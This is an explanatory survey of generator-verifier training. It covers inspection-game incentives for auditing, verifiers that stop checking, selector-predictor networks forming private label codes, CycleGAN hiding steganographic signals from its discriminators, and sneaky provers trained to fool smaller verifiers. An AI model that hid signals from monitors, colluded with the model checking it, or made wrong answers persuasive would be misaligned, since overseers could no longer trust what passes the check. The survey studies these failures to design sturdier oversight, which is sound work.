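
### The inspection game

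In the simplest version, the generator gives either a good answer or a persuasive bad one, and the verifier decides whether to audit it. An audit always reveals the truth. The generator earns r_A unless an audit exposes a bad answer, in which case it earns r_M. A bad answer also brings a bonus Ω, audited or not, because training on human ratings can reward persuasive mistakes. The verifier pays c for each audit, earns b if the answer is bad and loses f if it is good. Write p for the probability of a good answer, a for the probability of an audit, and L for the loss from exposure, r_A − r_M. The average rewards are:

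Generator, good answer: r_A

Generator, bad answer: r_A + Ω − aL

Verifier, audit: (1 − p)b − pf − c

Verifier, no audit: 0

Suppose L is larger than Ω and b is larger than c. If the verifier always audits, the generator earns more from good answers, and then the audits only cost the verifier money. If the verifier never audits, the generator earns more from bad answers, and then audits would pay. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with each player's two options earning the same:

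p = (b − c)/(b + f)

a = Ω/L

The share of good answers depends only on the verifier's rewards, and the share of audits depends only on the generator's. The table shows the effect with c = 0.2, f = 0.5 and Ω = 0.3.

| Rewards | Good answers | Answers audited | Bad answers that escape an audit, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1, L = 1 | 53% | 30% | 33% |
| b = 1, L = 2 | 53% | 15% | 40% |
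| b = 3, L = 1 | 80% | 30% | 14% |
| b = 3, L = 3 | 80% | 10% | 18% |

Doubling the generator's penalty leaves its behaviour unchanged and halves the auditing, so more bad answers get through. Tripling the verifier's bounty makes the generator behave better. A zero-sum bounty ties b to L, as in the first and last rows, although the whole game still isn't zero-sum because of the audit cost and the bonus. Raising such a bounty both improves the answers and reduces the checking. Political scientists described this "paradox of penalties" decades ago, and Agarwal and colleagues don't present the formula as new.

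### The error rate at which checking stops paying

The verifier's payoff also shows what happens if the generator improves for some other reason, such as more training on an answer key. Auditing pays only while the error rate e is above

(c + f)/(b + f)

With a bounty of b = 1, the verifier stops checking once fewer than 47% of answers are wrong, and with b = 3, once fewer than 20% are. To keep it checking when only 5% of answers are wrong, the bounty must be at least 13.5, and at 1% it must be at least 69.5. The required bounty keeps growing as errors become rarer, so no fixed bounty is large enough for every error rate.

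These thresholds are pessimistic, because the verifier in the model decides whether to audit before it knows anything about the answer, and every audit of a good answer counts as a false alarm. With b = 1, the verifier from the earlier example, which is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, earns more by checking than by staying silent whenever e is above 26%. Effort doesn't itself reduce a network's reward, so the cost c exists only if the developer adds it, for instance by penalising length. Without it, the threshold falls to about 5%. A more skilled verifier has a much lower threshold, but the threshold disappears only if the verifier never raises a false alarm.

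A generator's honest mistakes can be enough to keep a verifier checking. Agarwal and colleagues extend the model to a generator that sometimes fails while trying to answer well. If those failures alone make audits worthwhile, and the penalty L is large enough, the generator always tries and the verifier always audits, so the equilibrium is no longer mixed. With a 5% failure rate, this again requires a bounty above 13.5. But the verifier's reward depends on the judge's rulings, so a judge that wrongly condemns 5% of a perfect generator's answers supports exactly the same amount of auditing, with every bounty paid for a false conviction.

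A shared reward has a milder form of the same problem. In the earlier example with one retry after each rejection, the 90%-accurate verifier raises the shared reward, compared with accepting everything, by

0.8e(1 − e)

This is 0.168 at a 30% error rate and about 0.008 at 1%. It stays positive, so checking remains worthwhile when it carries no penalty, but the training signal for it almost disappears. At a 1% error rate, a checking penalty above 0.008 would make it negative.

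### Why the pair doesn't settle at the equilibrium

At the mixed equilibrium both of the generator's options earn the same, and so do both of the verifier's. Nothing holds either player there. If x is the distance of p from its equilibrium value, y is the distance of a from its own, and both players follow their gradients at the same speed, then away from the limits of 0 and 1

dx/dt = Ly,  dy/dt = −(b + f)x

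The generator and verifier cycle as the players do in the xy game, with different constants. When the verifier audits often, bad answers reduce the generator's expected reward, so they become rare. Auditing then reduces the verifier's expected reward, so it audits less and bad answers return. Agarwal and colleagues cite proofs that a broad family of learning rules cannot settle at a mixed equilibrium, and they judge their own method by the behaviour it produces rather than by the formula.

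When the generator's answers are at their best, the verifier's auditing has already fallen back to its equilibrium level and is still dropping. A developer who stops training then gets a good generator but a verifier that was learning to stop checking.

Hazan (2026), who co-wrote the paper, explains in *Alignment as Equilibrium Design* that "incentive" here means selection pressure during training, so neither model has to calculate its chances.

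### When the verifier commits first

The favourable result for bounties depends on both players choosing at the same time. Suppose instead that the verifier first commits to an audit rate and the generator then responds. With Ω = 0.3 and L = 1, the generator gives only good answers if the rate is above 30% and only bad ones if it is below. A verifier rewarded only through bounties does best just under 30%, because every answer is then bad and every audit earns a bounty.

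Giving the verifier a stake in the outcome helps, but a large enough bounty can outweigh that stake. In the next table, the verifier also loses 1 for each bad answer it doesn't audit.

| Share of good answers | Bounty of 1 | Bounty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 72% | 84% |
| Verifier commits first | 100% | 0% |

With a bounty of 1, the verifier loses an average of 0.21 per answer if it audits just over 30% of answers, which deters the generator from misbehaving, and 0.46 if it audits just under 30%, which doesn't. It therefore chooses to deter. With a bounty of 3, it still loses 0.21 by deterring misbehaviour but gains 0.14 by allowing it, so it audits just under 30%. Raising the bounty therefore ends deterrence in the second row, although the same increase improves the generator's behaviour in the first.

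This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' result that a verifier should commit first, because their verifier's loss came from its own mistakes on labelled questions, so it gained nothing when the prover behaved badly. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) likewise studies an enforcer who bears the harm from violations and the cost of enforcement. That enforcer investigates more when it commits first than when both players move simultaneously, and the offender offends less.

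The generator can also benefit from moving first. In the original game with a bounty of 1, it could hold its error rate just below 47%, where the verifier earns more by not auditing. The generator then keeps its bonus on nearly half its answers, and the verifier earns 0, the same as at the mixed equilibrium. The result looks like tacit cooperation, even though the rewards for a catch remain opposed. Leshem and Tabbach give a similar reading of criminal organisations that limit their activity while the police scale back enforcement, in which one side moves first and the other responds in its own interest.

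Ordinary co-training does not compute either kind of first move, because each model's update treats the other model as fixed. The risk arises with updates that anticipate the other model's response, such as the leader's update that Hammond and Adam-Day describe. A developer who uses such an update for the verifier should reward the verifier for accuracy or for the quality of the result, not for each error it catches.

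### People playing the game

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) starts from the theory's prediction that harsher punishment reduces inspections and leaves crime unchanged. Laboratory tests of this prediction have found that inspections do fall, but that offenders also respond to the punishment itself more than they would in equilibrium.

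Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the effect of inspectors' rewards with 200 people. "Citizens" could steal from one another, and "inspectors" could pay to detect it. In equilibrium, stronger rewards for inspectors should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspection rose. People reacted to their own incentives as well as to their opponents'. Networks trained by gradient descent do the same in the short run, so the table of equilibria poorly predicts how a particular training run will respond to a change in rewards.

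### Co-training with changing rewards

Agarwal and colleagues address the instability by adjusting the rewards during training. Their generator and verifier both start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open programming model, with separately trained adapters. The generator either writes a Python program or abstains. The verifier reads the problem and the program, then either abstains or writes one test that should fail if the program has a bug. The anchor is a set of reference tests that determines whether the program is correct.

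Training ran for 80 rounds. In each, the generator trained for 75 steps against a frozen verifier, and then the verifier trained for 75 steps against the new generator. Before every round, a bandit algorithm (one that learns the value of its options by repeatedly trying them) picked one of eight reward profiles. Some profiles gave more reward for abstaining, and others penalized missed bugs or false alarms more heavily. After the round, the algorithm scored the generator and verifier on separate problems. Correct programs raised the score most, exposed bugs and abstentions raised it a little, and wrong programs that the verifier missed lowered it a lot.

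The main measure is the share of all samples in which the generator attempted an answer and got it wrong. It began at 0.619.

| Training | Wrong attempts after 80 rounds |
|---|---|
| Bandit choosing among eight profiles | 0.286 |
| Fixed default profile | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Generator trained alone | 0.622 |

Much of the fall came from abstention, but the generator had learned to abstain selectively. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed on 86% of the problems it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems.

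The effect carried over to 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from recent programming contests. The rate of wrong attempts was 0.5675 with the bandit and 0.84 with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But the bandit-trained generator abstained so often that it solved fewer problems, and its total score on the researchers' own measure was lower than the untrained model's. It had learned how cautious to be on an easier set of problems.

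The verifier contributed less than the generator to the final result. Agarwal and colleagues saved eight versions of each model during the bandit run and tested all 64 pairings. Later generators almost always scored better, and their average rose from 0.049 for the first to 0.242 for the last. The verifiers' average rose from 0.043 to 0.197 by round 22 and ended at 0.173. The last generator scored 0.176 even with the untrained verifier.

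### What the fixed rewards test

Under the fixed default profile, the verifier had all but stopped checking at round 46, when it abstained on 99.7% of programs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the inspection game, arguing that the incentive to check disappeared once correct programs became common. That explanation fits poorly with their own figures, since about 60% of samples were still wrong attempts at the end of the run.

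A simpler possible cause is the reward table, under which a weak verifier can learn to abstain even while errors are common. The verifier earned 1 for exposing a bug, but it lost 1 for a false alarm, 0.15 for a test that missed a bug and 2 for an invalid output. Abstaining earned 0 on a wrong program and 0.05 on a correct one. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong, and the verifier's tests expose 30% of bugs and wrongly fail 30% of correct programs. It then averages about −0.003 by writing tests, even if none are invalid, and 0.02 by abstaining.

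Once the verifier had stopped checking, the generator had no reason to abstain, because an uncaught wrong program earned 0.1, the same as abstaining. If the verifier had caught half of all wrong programs, abstaining would have been the better choice whenever the generator's chance of success was below about 38%.

The other fixed scheme kept the verifier active. The verifier earned 1 for exposing a bug and 1 for a test that a correct program passed, with no penalties. But the generator's reward depended only on the reference tests, and was 0 for abstaining and for any wrong answer, whether or not the verifier caught it. The verifier had no influence on the generator, so this run can't show whether a fixed reward for exposing bugs deters errors.

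It is also unclear whether changing the rewards produced the gain. The bandit used every profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, so it did not clearly favour any of them. Weighted by use, the profiles gave the generator an average reward of about 0.17 for abstaining and 0.02 for an uncaught error, a constant incentive to abstain that the fixed default lacked. A run with rewards fixed at those averages would separate the effect of varying the rewards from the effect of their average values, but Agarwal and colleagues did not report one. The average values alone may not be enough, since a generator trained without a verifier, with rewards of 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for errors, ended up abstaining on 97.5% of samples.

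Each main result also comes from one training run with one random seed. The experiment is good evidence that a plausible fixed reward can make a verifier stop checking, but it isn't evidence against fixed bounties in general. The obvious fix is to penalize the verifier for staying silent about a wrong program. Two of the eight profiles did this, but neither had its own training run.

### Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

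Agarwal and colleagues also propose, without testing it, a scheme in which the verifier screens every answer and a more expensive judge rules on the ones it flags. The judge also reviews a random share ρ of the unflagged answers, and the verifier receives a penalty m if the judge finds a bug that the verifier missed. Neither the generator nor the verifier can predict which unflagged answers the judge will review. Every wrong answer therefore has a probability of at least ρ of reaching the judge, even if the verifier never flags anything.

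Random review makes silence costly, but the expected cost still shrinks with the error rate. If a verifier pays c to inspect an answer and then recognises every error, inspection beats silence when e is above

c/(b + ρm)

With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold is 20% without review. Reviewing a tenth of unflagged answers, with a penalty of 5 for each missed error, lowers it to about 13%. The generator's incentive to answer correctly isn't guaranteed either, because a verifier that flags correct answers more often than wrong ones can make correct answers riskier.

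Planting errors can give the verifier a reason to check even when the generator rarely makes mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues cite economics work showing that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally arranging violations for it to find. Similarly, a developer could mix known wrong answers, such as those from earlier versions of the generator, into the verifier's training. If the generator errs 1% of the time and checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of answers are wrong, about 19% of the verifier's examples would have to be planted. The planted errors would also have to resemble the generator's current mistakes, because a verifier that can recognise them can earn its bounties on those and has no reason to check anything else.

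## Early experiments with small networks that shared an objective

A verifier can also stop checking because the generator's output already reveals the verdict. Researchers studied this failure in small networks, mostly between 2016 and 2021, while trying to build classifiers whose decisions people could inspect. They trained two networks on a shared objective tied to correct labels. The messages between the networks were only a few words long, so people could read them and see what had gone wrong.

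### Selecting words and predicting from them

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the basic design, known as selective rationalization. One network, the selector, reads a whole text and picks out a few words. A second network, the predictor, sees only those words and predicts the label. The selector corresponds to the generator, since it produces the evidence, and the predictor corresponds to the verifier. Both networks minimise the same cost:

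(prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and skipped words)

The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours whole phrases. The training data don't mark which words matter. The selector is supposed to find them because the predictor needs them.

Training small networks on a shared objective worked well at first. Lei and colleagues used about 1.5 million beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and other qualities. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked the quality each sentence discussed. When the networks predicted the appearance rating, 96.3% of the words they selected came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an earlier method that selected words by how much weight a network gave them.

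### A private code

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label and pass it to the predictor as a single bit, using any consistent difference between selections. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a selector that picks a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. Once the predictor has learned this code, it is as accurate as the selector's own guess, although the selected punctuation explains nothing. Correct labels don't prevent this, because the predictions are correct.

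The punctuation code is hypothetical, but Yu and colleagues found something similar in reviews of beers' appearance. They trained Lei and colleagues' method with a penalty for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The selector tended to pick colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin by describing the colour, so the researchers inferred that the pair was using some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The evidence for such a code is thin, since reviewers may really prefer some colours to others. The pair's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text. Yu and colleagues' own method reached 80.4% and picked phrases such as "huge tan" and "thick lacing".

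In a more convincing experiment, they had a separate classifier read each text first and give its predicted label to the selector, which then only had to encode it. Yu and colleagues also added a third network as an opponent, which reads only the words the selector left out and learns to predict the label from them. The selector is penalised unless this opponent does worse than the predictor by a set margin. If the selector encodes the label in punctuation, it leaves out all the useful words, so the opponent predicts well and the selector is penalised. The selector and predictor still share an objective, and only the selector and the third network are opposed.

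The table shows results for short reviews of appearance alone. A classifier that read the full text scored 87.1%.

| Training | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Shared objective | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Shared objective and opponent | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Shared objective, selector given a label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with opponent | 85.3% | 73.6% |

In the third row, the predictor was almost as accurate as the full-text classifier, but a new network did nearly as well using only the discarded words, so the selector had left out most of the evidence. On longer reviews that covered several qualities, adding the opponent raised the share of selected words that matched people's annotations from 68.4% to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

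The opponent made little difference when the selector had no label to start from. On the longer reviews, it raised the match with people's annotations only from 86.1% to 86.5%. A shared objective therefore made codes possible, but they became a serious problem only when the selector already had a good idea of the answer. A generator that has become good at its task is in a similar position. Yu and colleagues also suggest that codes are less likely when the target is a rating on a continuous scale, as in the 2016 experiments, because the selector gets more detailed feedback.

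### An opponent that can copy the code

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) changed the opponent's role in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. For the positive class, one selector works on positive reviews and another on negative ones. Both are trained to make a third network, the discriminator, classify their selections as coming from positive reviews. The discriminator learns from the true labels to distinguish the two selectors' outputs. A second game does the same for the negative class, with the labels swapped.

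A punctuation code doesn't pay here because the opposing selector can copy it. Let f be the share of positive reviews in which the helpful selector picks a given word, and n the share of negative reviews that contain that word. The opponent does best by picking the word in a share of negative reviews equal to

min(f, n)

Suppose every review contains a full stop. If the helpful selector picks it in 90% of positive reviews, the opponent picks it in 90% of negative ones, and the discriminator can't use it to tell them apart. But suppose "delicious" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The opponent can pick it in at most 5% of negative reviews, so "delicious" remains useful evidence. The helpful selector therefore does best by picking words that are more common in positive reviews.

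The proof assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, which isn't true of ordinary text. The share of selected words that matched people's annotations was higher than with Lei and colleagues' method for appearance (76.2% versus 72.0%) but lower for aroma (50.3% versus 70.5%). Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotated passages on aroma often mix praise and complaint, while their method selects evidence for one side only.

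### Interlocking

Cooperating networks can also fail without using a code. The predictor learns only from the evidence the selector sends, so if the selector starts by sending poor evidence, the predictor learns to predict well only from that. Better evidence then produces worse predictions, and training doesn't push the selector to switch. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this problem interlocking and illustrates it with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. Each cell in the table gives the loss that both networks share.

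| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector sends sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector sends sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Like other games with shared rewards, this one has two equilibria, one worse than the other. The paper also explains why gradual change doesn't lead from the worse one to the better one. Let π be the probability that the selector sends sentence 1. The average loss is 20 − 19π with the first predictor and 2 + 8π with the second. If the pair always uses the better predictor for each π, its loss is the lower of the two. That loss is 2 at π = 0, rises to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, and then falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent that starts at π = 0 therefore stays there.

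By the paper's general theorem, the loss is concave in the selector's probabilities once the predictor has adapted, because the minimum of a set of straight lines is concave. The low points are therefore at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice. A predictor that could read both sentences well would remove the hump in this example, so the trap depends on the predictor having limited capacity or too little practice with the alternative.

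The researchers tested this by causing the failure deliberately. Beer reviews usually open with the beer's appearance, and the first sentence contained the right evidence about palate in only 0.2% of test reviews. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 20 passes through the data before joint training. By the end of joint training, the selector chose the first sentence in every review, yet accuracy was still 75.6%. In another test, they began each review with a comma or full stop, chosen to match the label 80% of the time. The selector again chose the first sentence every time. Accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 83.8% for the same method on unaltered reviews, so monitoring accuracy alone would have shown only a small drop.

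The remedy was a third cooperative network that read every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities, so each sentence with some weight contributed to training. In the punctuation test, this reduced how often the selector chose the first sentence from 100% to 29.6%. After the 20 passes of practice on first sentences, however, the selector still chose the first sentence 97.0% of the time.

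*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* also tested the 2019 opponent, which reads the words the selector leaves out. Methods were compared by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected words that people had marked) and recall (the share of marked words that were selected). On unaltered reviews of palate, F1 was 51.0 for the original method, 50.3 with the opponent and 58.0 with the extra cooperative network. The opponent can penalize the use of a code, but it doesn't train the predictor on evidence the predictor has never seen.

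### Misleading patterns in clean data

Selection can also make a useless pattern look informative. Suppose every review contains a full stop, and an untrained selector happens to pick it from 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. Of the full stops that reach the predictor, 60% come from positive reviews, although full stops are unrelated to the label in the original data. The predictor starts to treat a full stop as a positive sign. This rewards the selector for picking full stops from positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones, so the correlation grows.

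Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that this effect produced the earlier codes. In their first experiment, the selector picked about 10% of each text without regard to the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A second predictor, trained on full texts, scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so much of its 95% accuracy may have been memorisation.

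Liu and colleagues' second test is stronger evidence because it attacks the predictor directly. A third network picks words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. These attacks usually succeeded after ordinary cooperative training. Liu and colleagues then trained the predictor to give both labels equal probability whenever it read the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to about 50%. F1 improved in all nine comparisons on beer reviews, by up to 9 points, though each comparison used a single random seed.

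A successful attack doesn't always reveal a code, because a negative review may contain real praise for the attacker to pick. Training against the attacker could therefore teach the predictor to ignore good evidence. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor would still give positive evidence at least 75% confidence if that evidence is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

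### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Selections can be compared with people's annotations only where such annotations exist. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't need them. Their classifier, Arthur, receives one feature of an input, such as a patch of an image. The feature comes either from Merlin, who tries to get Arthur to name the correct class, or from Morgana, who tries to get him to name a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which of them sent it, and he can answer "Don't know". His training loss is a weighted average of his losses on Merlin's and Morgana's features, so he shares Merlin's objective and opposes Morgana's.

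Suppose sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and islands. Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code in which sea means "boat" and sky means "island". Morgana can then send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "Don't know" to both features. Merlin then has to send something that appears in only one class, such as the boat itself.

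The guarantee concerns precision, the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, a useless feature has a precision of 50%. Let c be the share of inputs for which Arthur fails to name the correct class from Merlin's feature, and s the share for which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one, each taken from the class where it is higher. Then, for equally common classes,

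precision ≥ 1 − c − ks/(1 − c + ks)

Here, k is κ/α, where α is the ratio of Morgana's success rate to Merlin's on inputs where she could use the same features, and κ depends on the data. If c and s are both 5% and k is 1, the precision is at least 90%. If Morgana is weaker and succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, k rises to 10 and the same error rates guarantee a precision of only about 61%.

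The number κ accounts for datasets in which Merlin and Arthur can classify most pictures correctly using individually uninformative features. Suppose one class has six pictures that each show a different fish and one picture of six fruits, while the other has six pictures that each show one of those fruits and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence of the class. Merlin can still send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur misclassifies only two of the 14 pictures. Here κ is 6. It is difficult to calculate for real data, and Wäldchen and colleagues assume that it is small. On pairs of handwritten digits, where they could estimate precision directly, the precision was never below the bound they calculated on that assumption.

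The theory behind Anil and colleagues' prover-verifier game assumes that a perfect verifier is possible. The Merlin-Arthur guarantee doesn't require perfect players or an equilibrium, because researchers can measure both error rates on test data after training. An outside auditor can also train a separate Morgana, as long as it is about as capable as Merlin.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method by trying to hide discrimination. Using census records, they trained Arthur to accept only men and penalised Merlin for sending the "sex" feature. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur continued to discriminate. When they gave Morgana enough weight in training, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. With a larger penalty, Merlin hid it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. Morgana can defeat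 an arbitrary code but not a real correlation in the data, so this result depended on removing "marital status" and "relationship", which correlate strongly with sex and which Merlin could otherwise have used.

Wäldchen and colleagues also show that an opponent that reads the leftover words can miss a code between the selector and the predictor. In an example modelled on theirs, "The film is good" and "The film is not bad" are positive reviews, while "The film is bad" and "The film is not good" are negative. The selector sends only "good" or "bad" when the review doesn't contain "not", and adds "The" when it does. The predictor can treat "The" as a sign of negation and classify every review correctly. The leftover words are either "film is not" or "The film is", and each appears once in each class, so the opponent can't do better than chance. Morgana could mislead the predictor by sending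 "good" alone from "The film is not good", which the predictor would classify as positive.

Morgana's attacks work because Arthur has to judge her feature by itself. If he sees both provers' features together, as in debate, he and Merlin can sometimes keep using a code that she can't exploit. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which no single feature is informative, but Merlin's feature still leads Arthur to the correct class whatever Morgana adds.

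*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) keeps the combination of a helpful prover and a hostile one, but uses concept encodings instead of raw inputs. It trains Arthur to reject Morgana's selections when he can't identify the true class. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) cites Merlin-Arthur classifiers as related work.

### A signal hidden from two opponents

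In CycleGAN, an image-translation system from 2017, two cooperating networks learned to exchange information despite each having an opponent. One network turns aerial photographs into maps, and the other turns maps into photographs. They share a loss that measures how much an image changes after passing through both. Each network's opponent is a discriminator that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

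Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned a photograph into a map, and a second reconstructed the photograph from that map. The reconstruction included details that were invisible in the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey. The first network had hidden the missing information in faint variations between neighbouring pixels of the map. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 ruined the reconstruction, as did ordinary JPEG compression.

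The shared loss rewarded this signal. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original. The pair could keep its loss low only by adding information that a map shouldn't contain. The discriminators didn't prevent this, because they were trained to judge whether the images looked real, and the altered maps still did.

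The second network also adapted to the hidden signal. Chu and colleagues could make it produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to an unrelated map. The pattern required became weaker during training, which means the second network was becoming more sensitive to such signals. The researchers describe this as cooperation between the networks.

### How much carries over to language models

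More capable networks haven't removed the problem. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) replaced the small selector with BERT, a pretrained language model, and found that powerful selectors usually made the selections less meaningful to people. To counter this, they randomly replaced some of the less important selected words during training, before the predictor read them, which makes a code built on such words unreliable. This method needs no opponent, and it improved F1 by up to 21% in relative terms. They tested it on film reviews and other texts because the beer reviews behind most of the earlier results had been withdrawn at the request of the website that owned them.

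Pretraining could still make codes less likely in language models. The small predictors started with no fixed interpretation of a comma or a colour, so they could learn any convention as easily as the ordinary meaning. A pretrained verifier can already interpret an argument, so a code would have to work better than that interpretation to replace it. But a generator that writes several hundred words can hide one bit in far more places than a selector that can pick only a few words from an existing text.

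A generator gains from revealing the correct verdict only if it benefits when the verifier is right. The selector benefits in this way, as does the model in *V1* that could submit empty programs. The small-network results therefore apply most directly to systems that reward the generator for the verifier's accuracy.

A generator and verifier can use a code to keep accuracy high, but a verifier that relies only on the generator's signal can't correct the generator's confident errors. On the longer beer reviews, the pair whose selector received a label was right 87.1% of the time, just below the 87.6% of a classifier that read the full text. The predictor appears to have repeated the supplied label, even when it was wrong.

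Developers can adapt some of the small-network tests to language models. They can give the verifier answers from a generator it has never trained with, or train an attacker against it, as Liu and colleagues did. They can also have a third model paraphrase each answer before the verifier reads it. This would disrupt signals in the wording, much as JPEG compression destroyed the signal in the maps, but it wouldn't remove a signal in the content, such as an empty program.

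## Language-model verifiers paid for catching errors

Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups trained language-model verifiers against generators that are rewarded when the verifier is wrong. The systems described here use an external reference, or anchor, to determine which model was right, so neither model has to persuade a judge. The anchors range from an answer key to a collection of human writing, and they often explain more of the result than the opposing rewards do.

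### The GAN objective and its balance problem

Most of these systems borrow from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A discriminator D sees examples from a reference collection and from the generator, and estimates the probability that an example x came from the collection. It maximises

average of log D(x) over reference examples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated examples

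The generator minimises the same quantity, so the game is zero-sum. The anchor is the record of where each example came from, which is weaker than an answer key because it doesn't show whether the example is right.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = ρ(x)/(ρ(x) + π(x))

where ρ(x) is how often x appears in the collection and π(x) is how often the generator produces it. If one kind of opening makes up 40% of the reference texts and 10% of the generated ones, D is 0.8 for that opening, and the generator gains by using it more. Once the generator also uses it 40% of the time, D falls to 0.5.

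The generator learns only from differences between scores. A weak discriminator gives every output about the same score, and so does a very strong one, because it rejects everything the generator produces. Suppose D = σ(a), where a is the discriminator's raw score and σ maps it to between 0 and 1. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, which is almost zero when the discriminator confidently rejects an output. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D, whose slope, 1 − D, is then close to 1. This keeps the generator learning, but its objective is no longer the exact opposite of the discriminator's.

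The same problem arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the verifier accepts all of them or rejects all of them, no answer is above average and the reward has no effect on the weights. A generator that succeeds completely also causes trouble, because the discriminator can do no better than chance once the generator matches the collection perfectly.

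### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted the prover-verifier game to school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted solutions that a weaker checker could follow. Depending on its prompt, one large model plays either a helpful prover, which defends correct answers, or a sneaky prover, which defends wrong ones. The verifier is a much smaller model, trained in the main experiments with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

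Training runs in rounds, and the verifier goes first. It gives each solution a score V. For a correct solution z⁺ and a wrong solution z⁻ to the same problem, it maximises

log σ(V(z⁺) − V(z⁻))

with a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. The prover then trains on a separate half of the problems against the frozen verifier. Both models restart from their initial weights in every round, so only the verifier's mix of training solutions changes.

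The prover's reward uses V′, a solution's score minus the average score of all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

| Solution | Prover's reward |
|---|---|
| More convincing than average, fits the role | V′ |
| More convincing than average, doesn't fit the role | −V′ |
| No more convincing than average | −1 |

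This rule puts persuasion ahead of correctness. A helpful prover loses 1 for a correct solution with V′ = −0.1, but only 0.5 for a wrong solution with V′ = 0.5. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because the alternative, which gave a reward of V for any solution that fitted the role and a flat −2 for any other, trained worse. With the alternative, the sneaky prover quickly produced wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing, and later verifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two provers settled into different styles, which the verifier could recognise without learning to find errors.

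The verifier is rewarded for accuracy, not for the provers' losses. The verifier and the helpful prover both gain when correct solutions are accepted, and only the sneaky prover's objective conflicts with the verifier's.

The researchers measured robustness by training new sneaky provers against the frozen verifiers, using three rewards. The attacks generally took longer against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, none succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

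The verifier's size raises the same balance problem as in a GAN. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

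A variant without assigned roles helps separate the effect of the labels from that of the sneaky prover. A single prover was rewarded only with the verifier's score and trained until its accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier then trained on labelled samples from that run. Over the rounds, provers generally took longer to exploit the verifier this way, but its resistance to the other two attacks improved only sometimes. Labelled examples of past exploits therefore seem to provide much of the protection, even when no prover is told to be wrong, though a dedicated sneaky prover may broaden that protection.

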